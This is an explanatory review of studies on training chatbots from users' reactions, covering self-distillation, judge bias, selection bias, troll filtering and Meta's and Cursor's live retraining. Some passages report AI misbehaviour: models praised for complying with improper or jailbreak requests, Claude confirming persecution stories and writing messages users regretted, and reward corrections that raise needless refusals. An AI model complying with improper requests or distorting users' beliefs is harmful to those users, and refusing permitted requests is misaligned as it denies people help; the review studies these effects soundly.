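Here π is the model's probability, yᵢ is the token in position i, y₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before it in the response, x is the conversation up to the request, and o is the follow-up. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

In one of the study's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the calculation for the first four tokens might look like this:

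| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The comma, where the response should have ended, receives nearly all of the penalty. The later tokens receive little because each token's probability is conditioned on the tokens before it, and "water" is still a natural continuation after "YES,". Making the comma less likely leaves more probability for the alternatives, including stopping after "YES". A single "bad" label for the whole response would have discouraged the correct answer along with the unwanted explanation.

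Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, a model learns to imitate a stronger one. In self-distillation, the model learns to imitate the predictions it makes when it can see the user's follow-up message, by reducing the KL divergence between those predictions and the ones it makes without the message. This doesn't require classifying the message as praise or complaint, or training a reward model.

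They also give a theoretical argument that the method serves the user. Under idealized assumptions, the expected advantage of a whole response is r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where r is the user's unobserved reward and Z is a normalizing term. The argument is weaker than it looks because Z also depends on the response, so a response with a higher advantage doesn't necessarily have a higher reward. It also assumes that the model uses Bayesian inference to work out which response came before the follow-up. "I said YES or NO only" is much more likely to follow a long answer than a bare "YES", so strict Bayesian inference from that message would raise the probability of the long answer. In practice the method can lower it, because the model is prompted to give a better answer in light of the message, not to guess what provoked it.

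### What self-distillation changed

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 50,000 follow-ups from 14,000 conversations. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a small subset of WildChat chosen because users had reacted to the responses. ChatGPT wrote those responses, so the models were learning from complaints about another model's output. Each cell in the table shows the score before and after training.

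| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, math and coding | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

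Only Qwen3-4B's performance on math and coding fell by more than 0.1 points. The same model also made the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, while every other gain was below 3 points. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can interpret follow-ups reliably, which smaller models may be unable to do.

The choice of conversations also mattered. Training Qwen3-8B on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations raised its AlpacaEval score by 1.4 points instead of 2.6, and lowered its math and coding score from 14.0 to 13.4.

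The gains didn't come from copying ChatGPT, since ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B on the same ChatGPT responses cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what users' messages say. A stricter test would replace each follow-up with a general hint, such as "the user would like a better answer", or with a follow-up from another conversation. If scores still rose, the content of the user's message would explain little of the gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no such test, but they give examples in which an unrelated follow-up has almost no effect. When a user got a draft email and then asked, "What is 27\*4?", the advantages throughout the email were close to zero.

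Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to one person. Qwen3-8B played a user who liked short, casual explanations for beginners, and Qwen3-4B trained on its replies as they arrived. After 50 replies, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. In another test, the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 replies, and the model soon adapted. Qwen3-8B was also the judge, so these results show that the model learned to match the clear, consistent preferences simulated by another language model. They warn that fast adaptation is also risky because the method can't distinguish ordinary feedback from a deliberate attempt to make the model unsafe.

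### One user's preference or everyone's

In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for a more formal version of a work email, and the method lowers the probability of "Hey", "Quick" and "Just". This user presumably wanted that change, but someone else writing to a close colleague might have liked the original. If they share a model, it will now write more formally for both of them.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate such preferences from mistakes. Suppose the user who got the pepper recipe replies, "That takes forty minutes! Could you make it spicier? And what should I watch tonight?" The method splits this message into three parts:

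- The time limit is a fix, because every good response to the original request would have met it.
- Extra spice is an optional refinement, since a mild recipe would also have been a valid response.
- The question about what to watch contains no lesson about the recipe.

Only fixes change the model's ordinary responses, through a version of self-distillation. A separately trained component handles refinements. It reads each new request and the model's response, then either leaves the response alone or suggests a change that seems to suit the request. The language model being trained classifies the follow-up messages itself, so if it misunderstood the time limit the first time, it may also misclassify the complaint.

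### Repeated rounds with human players

These methods learned from real users only through old conversations, and the researchers didn't send the trained models back to those users. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sent their trained models back to users, but their method uses only the verdict in each message.

Researchers built a game in which a person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes. The person describes three to five of them in ordinary language, perhaps as "the bat" or "two men", and the model has up to 20 turns to select exactly those shapes. After each round of about 330 games, a copy of the model that had not been trained on the game read the players' messages and labeled each of the model's moves by whether the player's response was positive or negative. The researchers then retrained the model on the moves with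 positive responses and had people play with it again.

Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. Little of this gain came from players learning how to describe shapes to the model, since the original version won only 33% of its games when Chen and colleagues brought it back in the last round.

Versions that also learned from negative responses did worse. A negative label discourages one selection out of many without indicating which one was right. The players' words often contained that information, as in "no, the other one", but the method reduced them to a label.

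The players were paid crowdworkers, and the game is much narrower than ordinary chatbot use. Its goal is also unusually clear, so a player knows at once whether a selection is correct. Repeated training can go wrong when users are less certain or more polite. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, found that small models retrained nightly on simulated users' reactions often improved and then got worse, in some cases because the users had politely thanked them for failures.

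### When the content made models worse

Liu and colleagues tested the value of the follow-up message's content more directly and got mixed results. They collected conversations in which a user complained and had GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than most of those the users had talked to, write a new response. They gave it only the user's request in one condition and added the original response and the complaint in the other. They then fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one set of new responses or the other, using 20,000 conversations each time.

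GPT-4 graded the trained models on two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 questions written by researchers, averaging about 92 tokens. WildBench has requests from real users that average about 499 tokens, and Liu and colleagues used 500 of them. In the table, the first score in each pair is for training on responses written without the complaint, and the second for responses written with it.

| Source of complaints | Model trained | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer questions) |
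|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions in three of the four comparisons and made almost no difference in the other. It hurt in every comparison on the longer questions. After training on responses to users' complaints, Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than the 26.0 it had scored before that training.

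Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's users already spell out what they want. Training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, and this may make it follow clear instructions less closely. Suppose someone asks for a quick dinner, gets an omelette and replies that they are allergic to eggs. A rewrite without eggs is better for that person. But the model is trained only on the request and the rewrite, which teaches it to avoid eggs for people who never mentioned an allergy.

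Scores from a separate reward model fit this explanation. Given only the original request, the model scored the response written with the complaint higher than the one written without it in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. When it was also given the complaint, those figures rose to 48% and 44%. Both are still below half, so unstated wishes can't be the whole problem.

These results don't directly contradict those of Jin and colleagues, who filtered their rewrites, gave the model each user's persona, and trained it to prefer the rewrites to the original responses instead of just imitating the rewrites. They too found that the follow-up message added very little on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which don't involve a particular user's preferences.

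### The case against the judges

Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who developed the five-part feedback taxonomy that Liu and colleagues used, think the judges are at fault. In their paper on planted errors, they repeated the comparison with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They first used Gemini 3 Flash to remove complaints that reflected one person's taste or circumstances, which left about 48%. Both models then revised each response with and without the complaint.

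A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and judged whether each revision had resolved it. In a separate evaluation, without seeing the complaint, it chose the better of the two revisions or called a tie.

| Result on real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint resolved by the revision made without it | 70% | 26% |
| Complaint resolved by the revision made with it | 89% | 53% |
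| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint, all cases | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred it where only that revision had resolved the complaint | 34.0% | 54.0% |

The complaints helped both models resolve more problems, but the judge usually preferred the revisions made without them. The last row covers the cases in which only one revision dealt with the user's problem, 215 for Gemini 3 Flash and 274 for Qwen3-8B. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a good judge should have chosen that revision nearly every time.

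They suspect that a language model has trouble recognizing when a revision corrects an error it couldn't have found itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions of responses with planted errors, using cases where only the revision made with feedback was correct. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback. If judges do miss such corrections, studies that rely on these judges will underestimate the value of users' messages, especially when the messages contain something the model didn't know.

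### How well the reply holds up

The resolution rates favor the model that received feedback, because the judge checks whether a revision did what the complaint asked, and only that model was given the complaint. It was bound to do better unless it ignored the user. The rise from 70% to 89% therefore shows that Gemini 3 Flash can follow a request for a change, but not that the change improved the response. With planted errors, doing what the complaint asks is much the same as improving the response, since the complaint always points to a real mistake. A real user may be wrong or may object to something minor, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is only an approximation on real conversations.

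The judge's verdicts on resolution are also unreliable there. Their agreement with human annotators was high on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but not far above chance on 63 revisions from real conversations (kappa 0.24). These verdicts determine which cases go into the last row of the table, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been correct choices.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, the revision made with the complaint always fixes the problem, and the revision made without it does so in 750. If the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, the measured resolution rates will be 90% and 70%, almost the same as the real figures for Gemini 3 Flash. About 270 conversations will appear to have been fixed only with the complaint. In roughly 68 of these, or a quarter, both revisions will have fixed the problem, and a preference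 for the one made without the complaint could easily be right. A kappa of 0.24 suggests that the judge's actual error rate was higher than one in ten, although the sample was small and the annotators may have made mistakes too.

There are enough of these cases to reverse the overall result. Across all 1,000 complaints, the judge preferred the revisions Gemini 3 Flash made without the complaint by about 55% to 33%. If the judge had chosen the other revision in all 215 disputed cases, the revisions made with the complaint would have won by about 47% to 42%. If a quarter of those cases were mislabeled and the judge's original choices stood in that quarter, the two kinds of revision would be about even. The reply gives good reason to doubt that complaints make revisions worse, but it doesn't establish that complaints make them better overall.

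The planted errors are stronger evidence that judges can miss a real correction. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always preferred an original response to a copy with one error inserted, so it could spot these errors when nothing else differed. But in the 205 cases out of 2,000 where Gemini 3 Flash removed the error only with the help of feedback, the judge preferred the corrected revision to the one made without feedback just 54.6% of the time. Revisions made without feedback more often changed tone, formatting or structure, and these changes may have distracted the judge from the remaining error. The problem is limited to the minority of errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix without feedback.

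Biased judging less clearly explains the results of Liu and colleagues. They trained models and tested them on new questions, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised existing responses and expect the same pattern to appear after training. GPT-4 also graded both of Liu and colleagues' tests using the same instructions, and on MT-Bench it favored the models trained with users' complaints. To explain the results, the bias would have to be much stronger on WildBench than on MT-Bench. It could be, because WildBench's questions are harder and judges seem to do worse on problems they can't solve. But a simpler explanation, that the models had learned to add things nobody asked for, would also produce this result.

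Human judgments could help settle the matter, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in a small trial that people had great difficulty choosing between the revisions. The responses were long, often differed only in small details, and covered topics that required expert knowledge. The users who wrote the complaints knew what they wanted, but they never saw either revision.

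## Which users react, and what they reward

Even when a developer interprets every reaction correctly, the reactions as a whole can mislead. People who react may want different things from people who stay silent, and some users praise a chatbot for responses it shouldn't have given.

### When a minority writes most of the feedback

Suppose a chatbot ends a recipe with a cooking tip, and 1,000 people read it. Most like the tip, but the people it annoys are ten times as likely to mention it.

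| Opinion of the tip | Users | Share who mention it | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| Annoying | 200 | 20% | 40 |

The annoyed users are 20% of the audience but write 71% of the feedback. A developer who treated this feedback as representative would remove a tip that the other 80% liked.

Let q be the share of users who are satisfied, r₊ the share of satisfied users who react, and r₋ the share of dissatisfied users who react. Then:

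praise / complaints = q / (1 − q) × r₊ / r₋

In the example this is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, or 16 to 40. A reward model could rank two responses correctly despite unequal reaction rates if r₊ / r₋ were the same for every response, because the better-liked one would still have the higher ratio of praise to complaints.

The ranking can fail when the rates differ between responses. Suppose only 70% of users are satisfied with the recipe without the tip, but the other 30% mind so little that only 5% of them complain. If 2% of the satisfied users send praise, 1,000 users will send 14 messages of praise and 15 complaints. The feedback is 48% positive, compared with 29% for the recipe with the tip, although fewer users like the recipe without it.

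*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system that appeared to satisfy users 34% of the time in raw feedback and 83% after correction. The 83% is an estimate that the counts alone can't confirm. In the recipe example, the developer sees only 16 messages of praise and 40 complaints. The developer would see the same counts if 400 people found the tip useful and 4% of them said so, while 600 found it annoying and 6.7% of them said so.

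Morandi and Viswanathan added rough assumptions to a statistical model about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users react, and let those rates vary by topic. They tested this on simulated feedback, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. Their estimates were within 4 to 13 percentage points of those scores, while the raw feedback was off by 25 to 43 points. Similar models without the assumptions were off by 22 to 33 points.

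The feedback alone doesn't seem to give a developer the necessary information, although they write that it does. In the recipe example, complaints outnumber praise by 2.5 to 1, while dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to react as satisfied ones. A developer needs the second ratio to work out q, and probably has to survey some silent users to find that ratio.

### BlenderBot's adversarial users

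Some of the people who react are trying to provoke the chatbot. Xu and colleagues class a BlenderBot 3 conversation as adversarial if Meta's safety classifier flags more than 5% of the messages. They put the share of adversarial conversations at about 30%, although their counts (60,128 of 227,637) give 26%. The share rises to 42% with a 2% cutoff and 47% with a 1% cutoff. In a conversation of average length, two flagged messages are enough to pass the 5% cutoff, so the group probably includes people who swore a couple of times as well as determined trolls.

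Crowdworkers judged 23% of users' messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations, compared with 4.8% in other conversations. They also judged fewer of BlenderBot's messages good in adversarial conversations (77.2%, compared with 85.5%).

Users pressed the rating buttons on about 3.1% of the bot's messages in adversarial conversations, compared with 5.0% in other conversations. Adversarial conversations contained 29% of both the bot's and the users' messages but, going by those rates, only about 20% of the ratings. A developer who switches from ratings to next-turn reactions therefore gets feedback from many more people, but also gives adversarial users more weight.

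The table breaks down Xu and colleagues' comparison of users' ratings with crowdworkers' judgments. It shows how often crowdworkers considered a message good.

| User's rating of the bot's message | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No rating | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Disliked as off-topic | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
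| Disliked as nonsensical | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked for another reason | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |

Dislikes are much more informative than likes. A liked message was only 7 percentage points more likely to be good than an unrated one, while a message flagged as off-topic was 44 points less likely. Ratings still correlated positively with message quality in adversarial conversations, and Xu and colleagues suggest that much of this feedback was genuine.

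Crowdworkers approved of almost half of the messages users had flagged as inappropriate. Some of those flags may have been jokes or attempts to mislead the developers. But a remark can also offend the person it is addressed to without bothering a stranger who reads it later, so the disagreement doesn't prove the users were wrong.

### Finding users who give misleading feedback

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to remove misleading feedback. In their benchmark, SafetyMix, simulated users label real messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. Each experiment used 200 training messages, about ten per user. Half the users were honest and half were trolls. The standard trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong.

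The removal methods start with cross-validation. The researchers divide the data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and have it predict the labels in the part they left out. A label that differs from the prediction is suspect. One method removes each suspect label, and another removes all the labels from any user with too many suspect ones. A combined method removes all the labels from the worst users and then the suspect labels from everyone else.

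A gentler method gives each label a score and removes those below a threshold:

score = αf + (1 − α)g

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. If α is 0.5 and f is 0.6, the score is 0.75 when the user's other labels average 0.9, but 0.4 when they average 0.2. A doubtful label can therefore be kept or discarded depending on how reliable the user is.

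The table shows the error rate of the final classifier. In the last column, the trolls send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognize, such as insults without rude words, and label them all safe.

| Labels removed | No trolls | Standard trolls | Trolls who label everything safe | Trolls who send only disguised unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Suspect labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
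| All labels from suspect users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Worst users, then suspect labels | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Low scores | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Every misleading label, using the known answers | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

The combined method did best against standard trolls, cutting the error rate from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% that perfect removal would achieve, but nearly half of the labels it removed weren't misleading. Removing whole users without checking individual labels was less effective, because even trolls gave some correct labels and there was little data to spare.

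All four methods made the classifier worse when trolls sent only disguised unsafe messages. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labeled examples of such messages. Cross-validation can detect a false label only if enough honest users have labeled similar messages correctly.

The researchers also tried the scoring method on 527 messages that people had written to BlenderBot 3. Considering a user's other messages helped identify low-quality ones. That supports the idea that bad behavior comes in clusters, but it doesn't test whether the method can find misleading ratings, because these messages had none.

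Xu and colleagues removed users whose thumbs ratings often disagreed with a model's predictions, which raised their reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on a quarter as many labels from crowdworkers reached 88.8%. But crowdworkers also labeled the test messages, which favored that model, so the gap doesn't show that the users' ratings were careless or dishonest.

Removing people whose feedback disagrees with the model's predictions can also make an unrepresentative sample worse. In the recipe example, a model trained on the feedback would predict that users dislike the tip. Praise for the tip would then look suspect, and the developer might remove the few people from the satisfied majority who had commented.

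### Praise for unsafe or unhelpful responses

Liu and colleagues measured the toxicity of 6,000 user messages from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. A third of the messages had led to a response that the user then praised, a third had led to one that the user criticized, and the rest were chosen at random. In both collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request instead of refusing it.

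In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the requests that led to praise were also less clear and specific than the others. Many came from people who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and used praise to encourage it to go further. In those cases, a message like "Great, keep going" may be meant more to influence the next response than to judge the last one. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were slightly better than average, so this behavior may be more common on a site where people come to test models.

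The size of the effect is uncertain because GPT-4o mini, which labeled the feedback, was about as unreliable with praise as with complaints. When it labeled whole conversations, only 26% of the messages it identified as praise were praise. Random errors would have made the difference in toxicity look smaller than it was, but a higher rate of false positives in toxic conversations could have made it look larger.

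Liu and colleagues also trained two models to favor responses that drew praise and avoid those that drew complaints. With feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna-7B's score stayed at 6.09 on MT-Bench and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench. Mistral-7B improved on MT-Bench and barely changed on WildBench. The wrong labels could explain these results just as well as users' questionable taste. Neither test measures whether a model had become more willing to answer harmful requests.

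Users can also approve of responses they later regret acting on. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant, Claude, risked distorting a user's beliefs, judgments or actions. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word, and a few of those users later wrote that the messages hadn't sounded like them. Users gave a thumbs up at an above-average rate in conversations with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion.

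Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The finding is also a correlation among people who chose to give feedback, so it doesn't establish that training on their ratings would make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also found that risky conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they can't tell how much of the increase came from changes in who was sending feedback.

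### Complaints about justified refusals

People also complain when a chatbot is right to refuse. *WildReward* corrected the labels from 572 such complaints, which it found by using a language model to recheck the negative labels. The model used the request and the response to classify whether the chatbot had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful.

The researchers tested the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of the reward model with and without this correction. Each test question came with a refusal and an answer, and the reward model had to score the appropriate one higher.

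| Training data | Accuracy when refusing is right | Accuracy when answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| With the correction | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, the reward model usually scored an answer higher than a refusal, even when the request was harmful. The correction reduced that error but made needless refusals score higher more often, in 28% of the cases where the chatbot should have answered. Average accuracy across the two kinds of request rose from 63% to 81%, but a chatbot trained on the corrected rewards might turn down many harmless requests. Accuracy on chat, math and code changed by no more than a percentage point.

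The 572 examples are only 0.3% of the data, but they can matter so much because refusals are rare in these conversations. Liu and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of the WildChat responses they sampled. At that rate, the 186,000 examples in the dataset would contain fewer than 1,900 refusals, and the 572 would make up at least 30% of them. Refusals also tend to be worded alike, so a reward model can easily learn to score them all high or low.

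*WildReward* is unclear about what data the comparison model was trained on. It says the researchers left out the corrected data, but it also attributes the fall in accuracy to valid refusals that kept their negative labels. The second account would better explain the model's strong preference for answering.

### How much of the gain comes from filtering

Jin and colleagues trained a chatbot on responses rewritten based on users' follow-ups, and found that the method barely worked until they filtered the rewrites. The table shows the improvement in points over the untrained model.

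| Test | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences of WildChat users, as judged by o3 | +2.5 | +23.4 |
| Average of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard | +3.3 | +17.7 |

The gains with filtering are somewhat different when calculated from the scores in their main results, at 19.5 and 22.1 points, but on either set of figures more than four-fifths of the improvement disappears without the filter.

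On the available evidence, the filter mattered more than the user's follow-up message, since most of the gain on the user-based test remained when the model wrote new responses without seeing that message. The filter still needs good responses to choose from, so this doesn't mean that it produced most of the improvement alone. Jin and colleagues don't report a version with neither the message nor the filter, which would help show how much each contributed.

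The filter relied on Athene-RM-8B, a conventional reward model, which also received a summary of each user's preferences. It kept a rewrite only if all of these were true:

- The rewrite scored at least as high as the original response.
- The rewrite scored no more than one point higher.
- The original response scored at least −1.
- The original response was fairly long.

The second rule exists because a large gap often means the request was ambiguous. But it also discards the cases where the user's feedback led to the biggest improvement, as measured by the reward model. The length rule probably removes many simple questions with short answers.

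A method meant to learn directly from users still depended on annotators' preferences, because it used a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to decide which users' feedback to trust, and conventional reward models learn mostly from annotated preference pairs. If a user asked for something that Athene-RM-8B scored poorly, the rewritten response was left out of the training data.

Jin and colleagues also narrowed down the users before filtering the rewrites. They kept English conversations from people who had 3 to 100 conversations and whom a language model classified as giving meaningful feedback. Their training data for this method came from 1,268 users, while WildChat contains conversations from more than 200,000 IP addresses. The results therefore describe what a chatbot can learn from people who come back and explain what they want. These people may be quite different from those who ask one question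 and leave.

### More users or more data from each user

Two experiments suggest that a fixed amount of feedback is more useful when it comes from more people. Jin and colleagues compared training on a few interactions from each of their 1,268 users with training on a similar amount of data from 10 users. The model trained on more users did better on the user-based test, and its lead tended to grow as they added data. *WildReward* compared pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other. The reward model trained on more users was more accurate at every size tested.

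The benefit may come from a wider range of opinions or from a wider range of requests. Ten people who use a chatbot heavily may keep asking about the same few subjects, so their conversations would train a model on fewer kinds of task. Matching the subjects in the two datasets would have helped separate these explanations, but neither study did this.

Either way, a developer with plenty of logs could limit how many reactions they use from each person. This would also stop one troll from supplying hundreds of labels. The limit wouldn't help with the cooking tip, because the 40 complaints came from 40 different people.

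## Learning from reactions in a live product

Most of the experiments so far trained a model once, on past conversations. Once a company deploys the trained model, the model influences the user messages that will train the next version. Suppose the developer of the recipe chatbot rewards it for getting replies, and the new version ends every recipe with a question. Users answer the questions, so the next logs contain many replies to questions and few other responses to compare them with. Alexa had a similar problem when its silent rewrites made faulty requests look successful.

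### One cycle from log to release

For the recipe chatbot, a full cycle might go like this:

1. The company logs a day of conversations, including one in which the chatbot suggested the forty-minute peppers and the user replied, "I said twenty minutes."
2. A language model labels each response according to the user's reaction, and the peppers get a low score.
3. The company trains a new version to give low-scoring responses less often.
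4. It tries the new version on stored questions and then in an A/B test, which gives the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another.
5. If the new version does better, the company releases it to everyone and starts logging again.

The next cycle starts from different data. If the new version keeps to time limits, complaints about them disappear from the logs, so later training may do little to stop the fault from returning. The group of users has changed too, because anyone who gave up on the chatbot over the peppers no longer provides feedback on its other faults.

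Old reactions also become less useful as the model changes. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain why, using a feature of the Cursor code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. They train it with a policy gradient method, which relies on this result:

∇J = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's suggestion (or its choice to suggest nothing), π(a | s) is the probability of the model choosing a in state s, and R is the reward. ∇ stands for the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. The average E must cover choices made by the current model, but after one update the stored suggestions come from the previous model. Cursor therefore releases the new model and collects fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

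In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. The model therefore earns more by showing nothing when p is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

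Fresh data also helped with Meta's social chatbots. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, active users engaged 10.6% more with the model trained on recent prompts.

Meta's reward models also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted only 50.3% of their choices in live chats from an October batch, no better than guessing. A model retrained with that batch reached 64.4%. The feedback loop may not explain all of the decline, because the product and the annotators' questions were changing as well as the chatbot.

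*AIGQ* (2026) directly tests frequent updates in a system that suggests searches to users of the shopping app Taobao. In a ten-day A/B test, retraining the system daily on users' clicks raised the click rate compared with leaving it unchanged, though clicks are much easier to interpret than messages.

### Meta's social characters

CharacterFlywheel is Meta's process for improving the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues built 15 generations of the model between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from Llama 3.1. They released the last eight after the public launch in July 2024 and ran a seven-day A/B test of each against the version then in use.

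They measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days in the test period on which a user engaged with the product. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engaged at all.

Depth can rise even if no user sends more messages. If half the users send ten messages a week and the other half send two, the average is six. If the less active half leaves, the average becomes ten. Breadth would fall, so a developer needs to look at both.

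The table shows the changes with approximate 95% margins. The last two columns show how often a reward model preferred the new version's responses to the old version's, on prompts from users and from Meta's internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred on user prompts | Preferred on internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
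| V10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but only six did in their detailed results. V8 did slightly worse on breadth and V12 did worse on depth, so seven versions improved on each measure. Five of the improvements on each measure were statistically significant. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions.

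Some of the gains came from new features. V9 could generate images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%, the same as V9's total improvement. V10 could also send images without being asked, which Nie and colleagues describe as the main reason for its gain.

### How users' reactions entered Meta's training

Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict five reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down, and written feedback about the response. The first is the same signal as BlenderBot's "replied" rule, with a time limit added.

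In the end they used only the predicted reply and the predicted thumbs up, and only to help choose training examples. For each prompt from recent conversations, a model wrote several responses, and the highest-scoring one became an example to imitate if its score passed a threshold. The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging response in each pair.

Nie and colleagues don't report an A/B test with and without the predicted reply, so we don't know how much it contributed to the engagement gains. The gains are therefore weak evidence for training on replies.

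In a small study, the reply and thumbs-up classifiers mostly agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better. The researchers still decided against using them as rewards for reinforcement learning, because they found several biases:

- Users often skipped the thumbs up after a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the classifier favored long answers over questions.
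- Thumbs up were common at the end of conversations, among thanks and good nights, much as hearts were in Meta's other experiment.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between, for example, romantic role-play and image requests, so a classifier could do well just by recognizing the type of conversation.
- The classifiers relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

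The last two biases fit the concern about BlenderBot's classifiers, which could also have gained accuracy from the context without judging the response.

V12's failure was another reason for caution. The reward model strongly preferred V12 on user prompts, but real users engaged less deeply with it. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too hard and decided to keep the reward model's preference rate below 65% in future, ideally around 60%.

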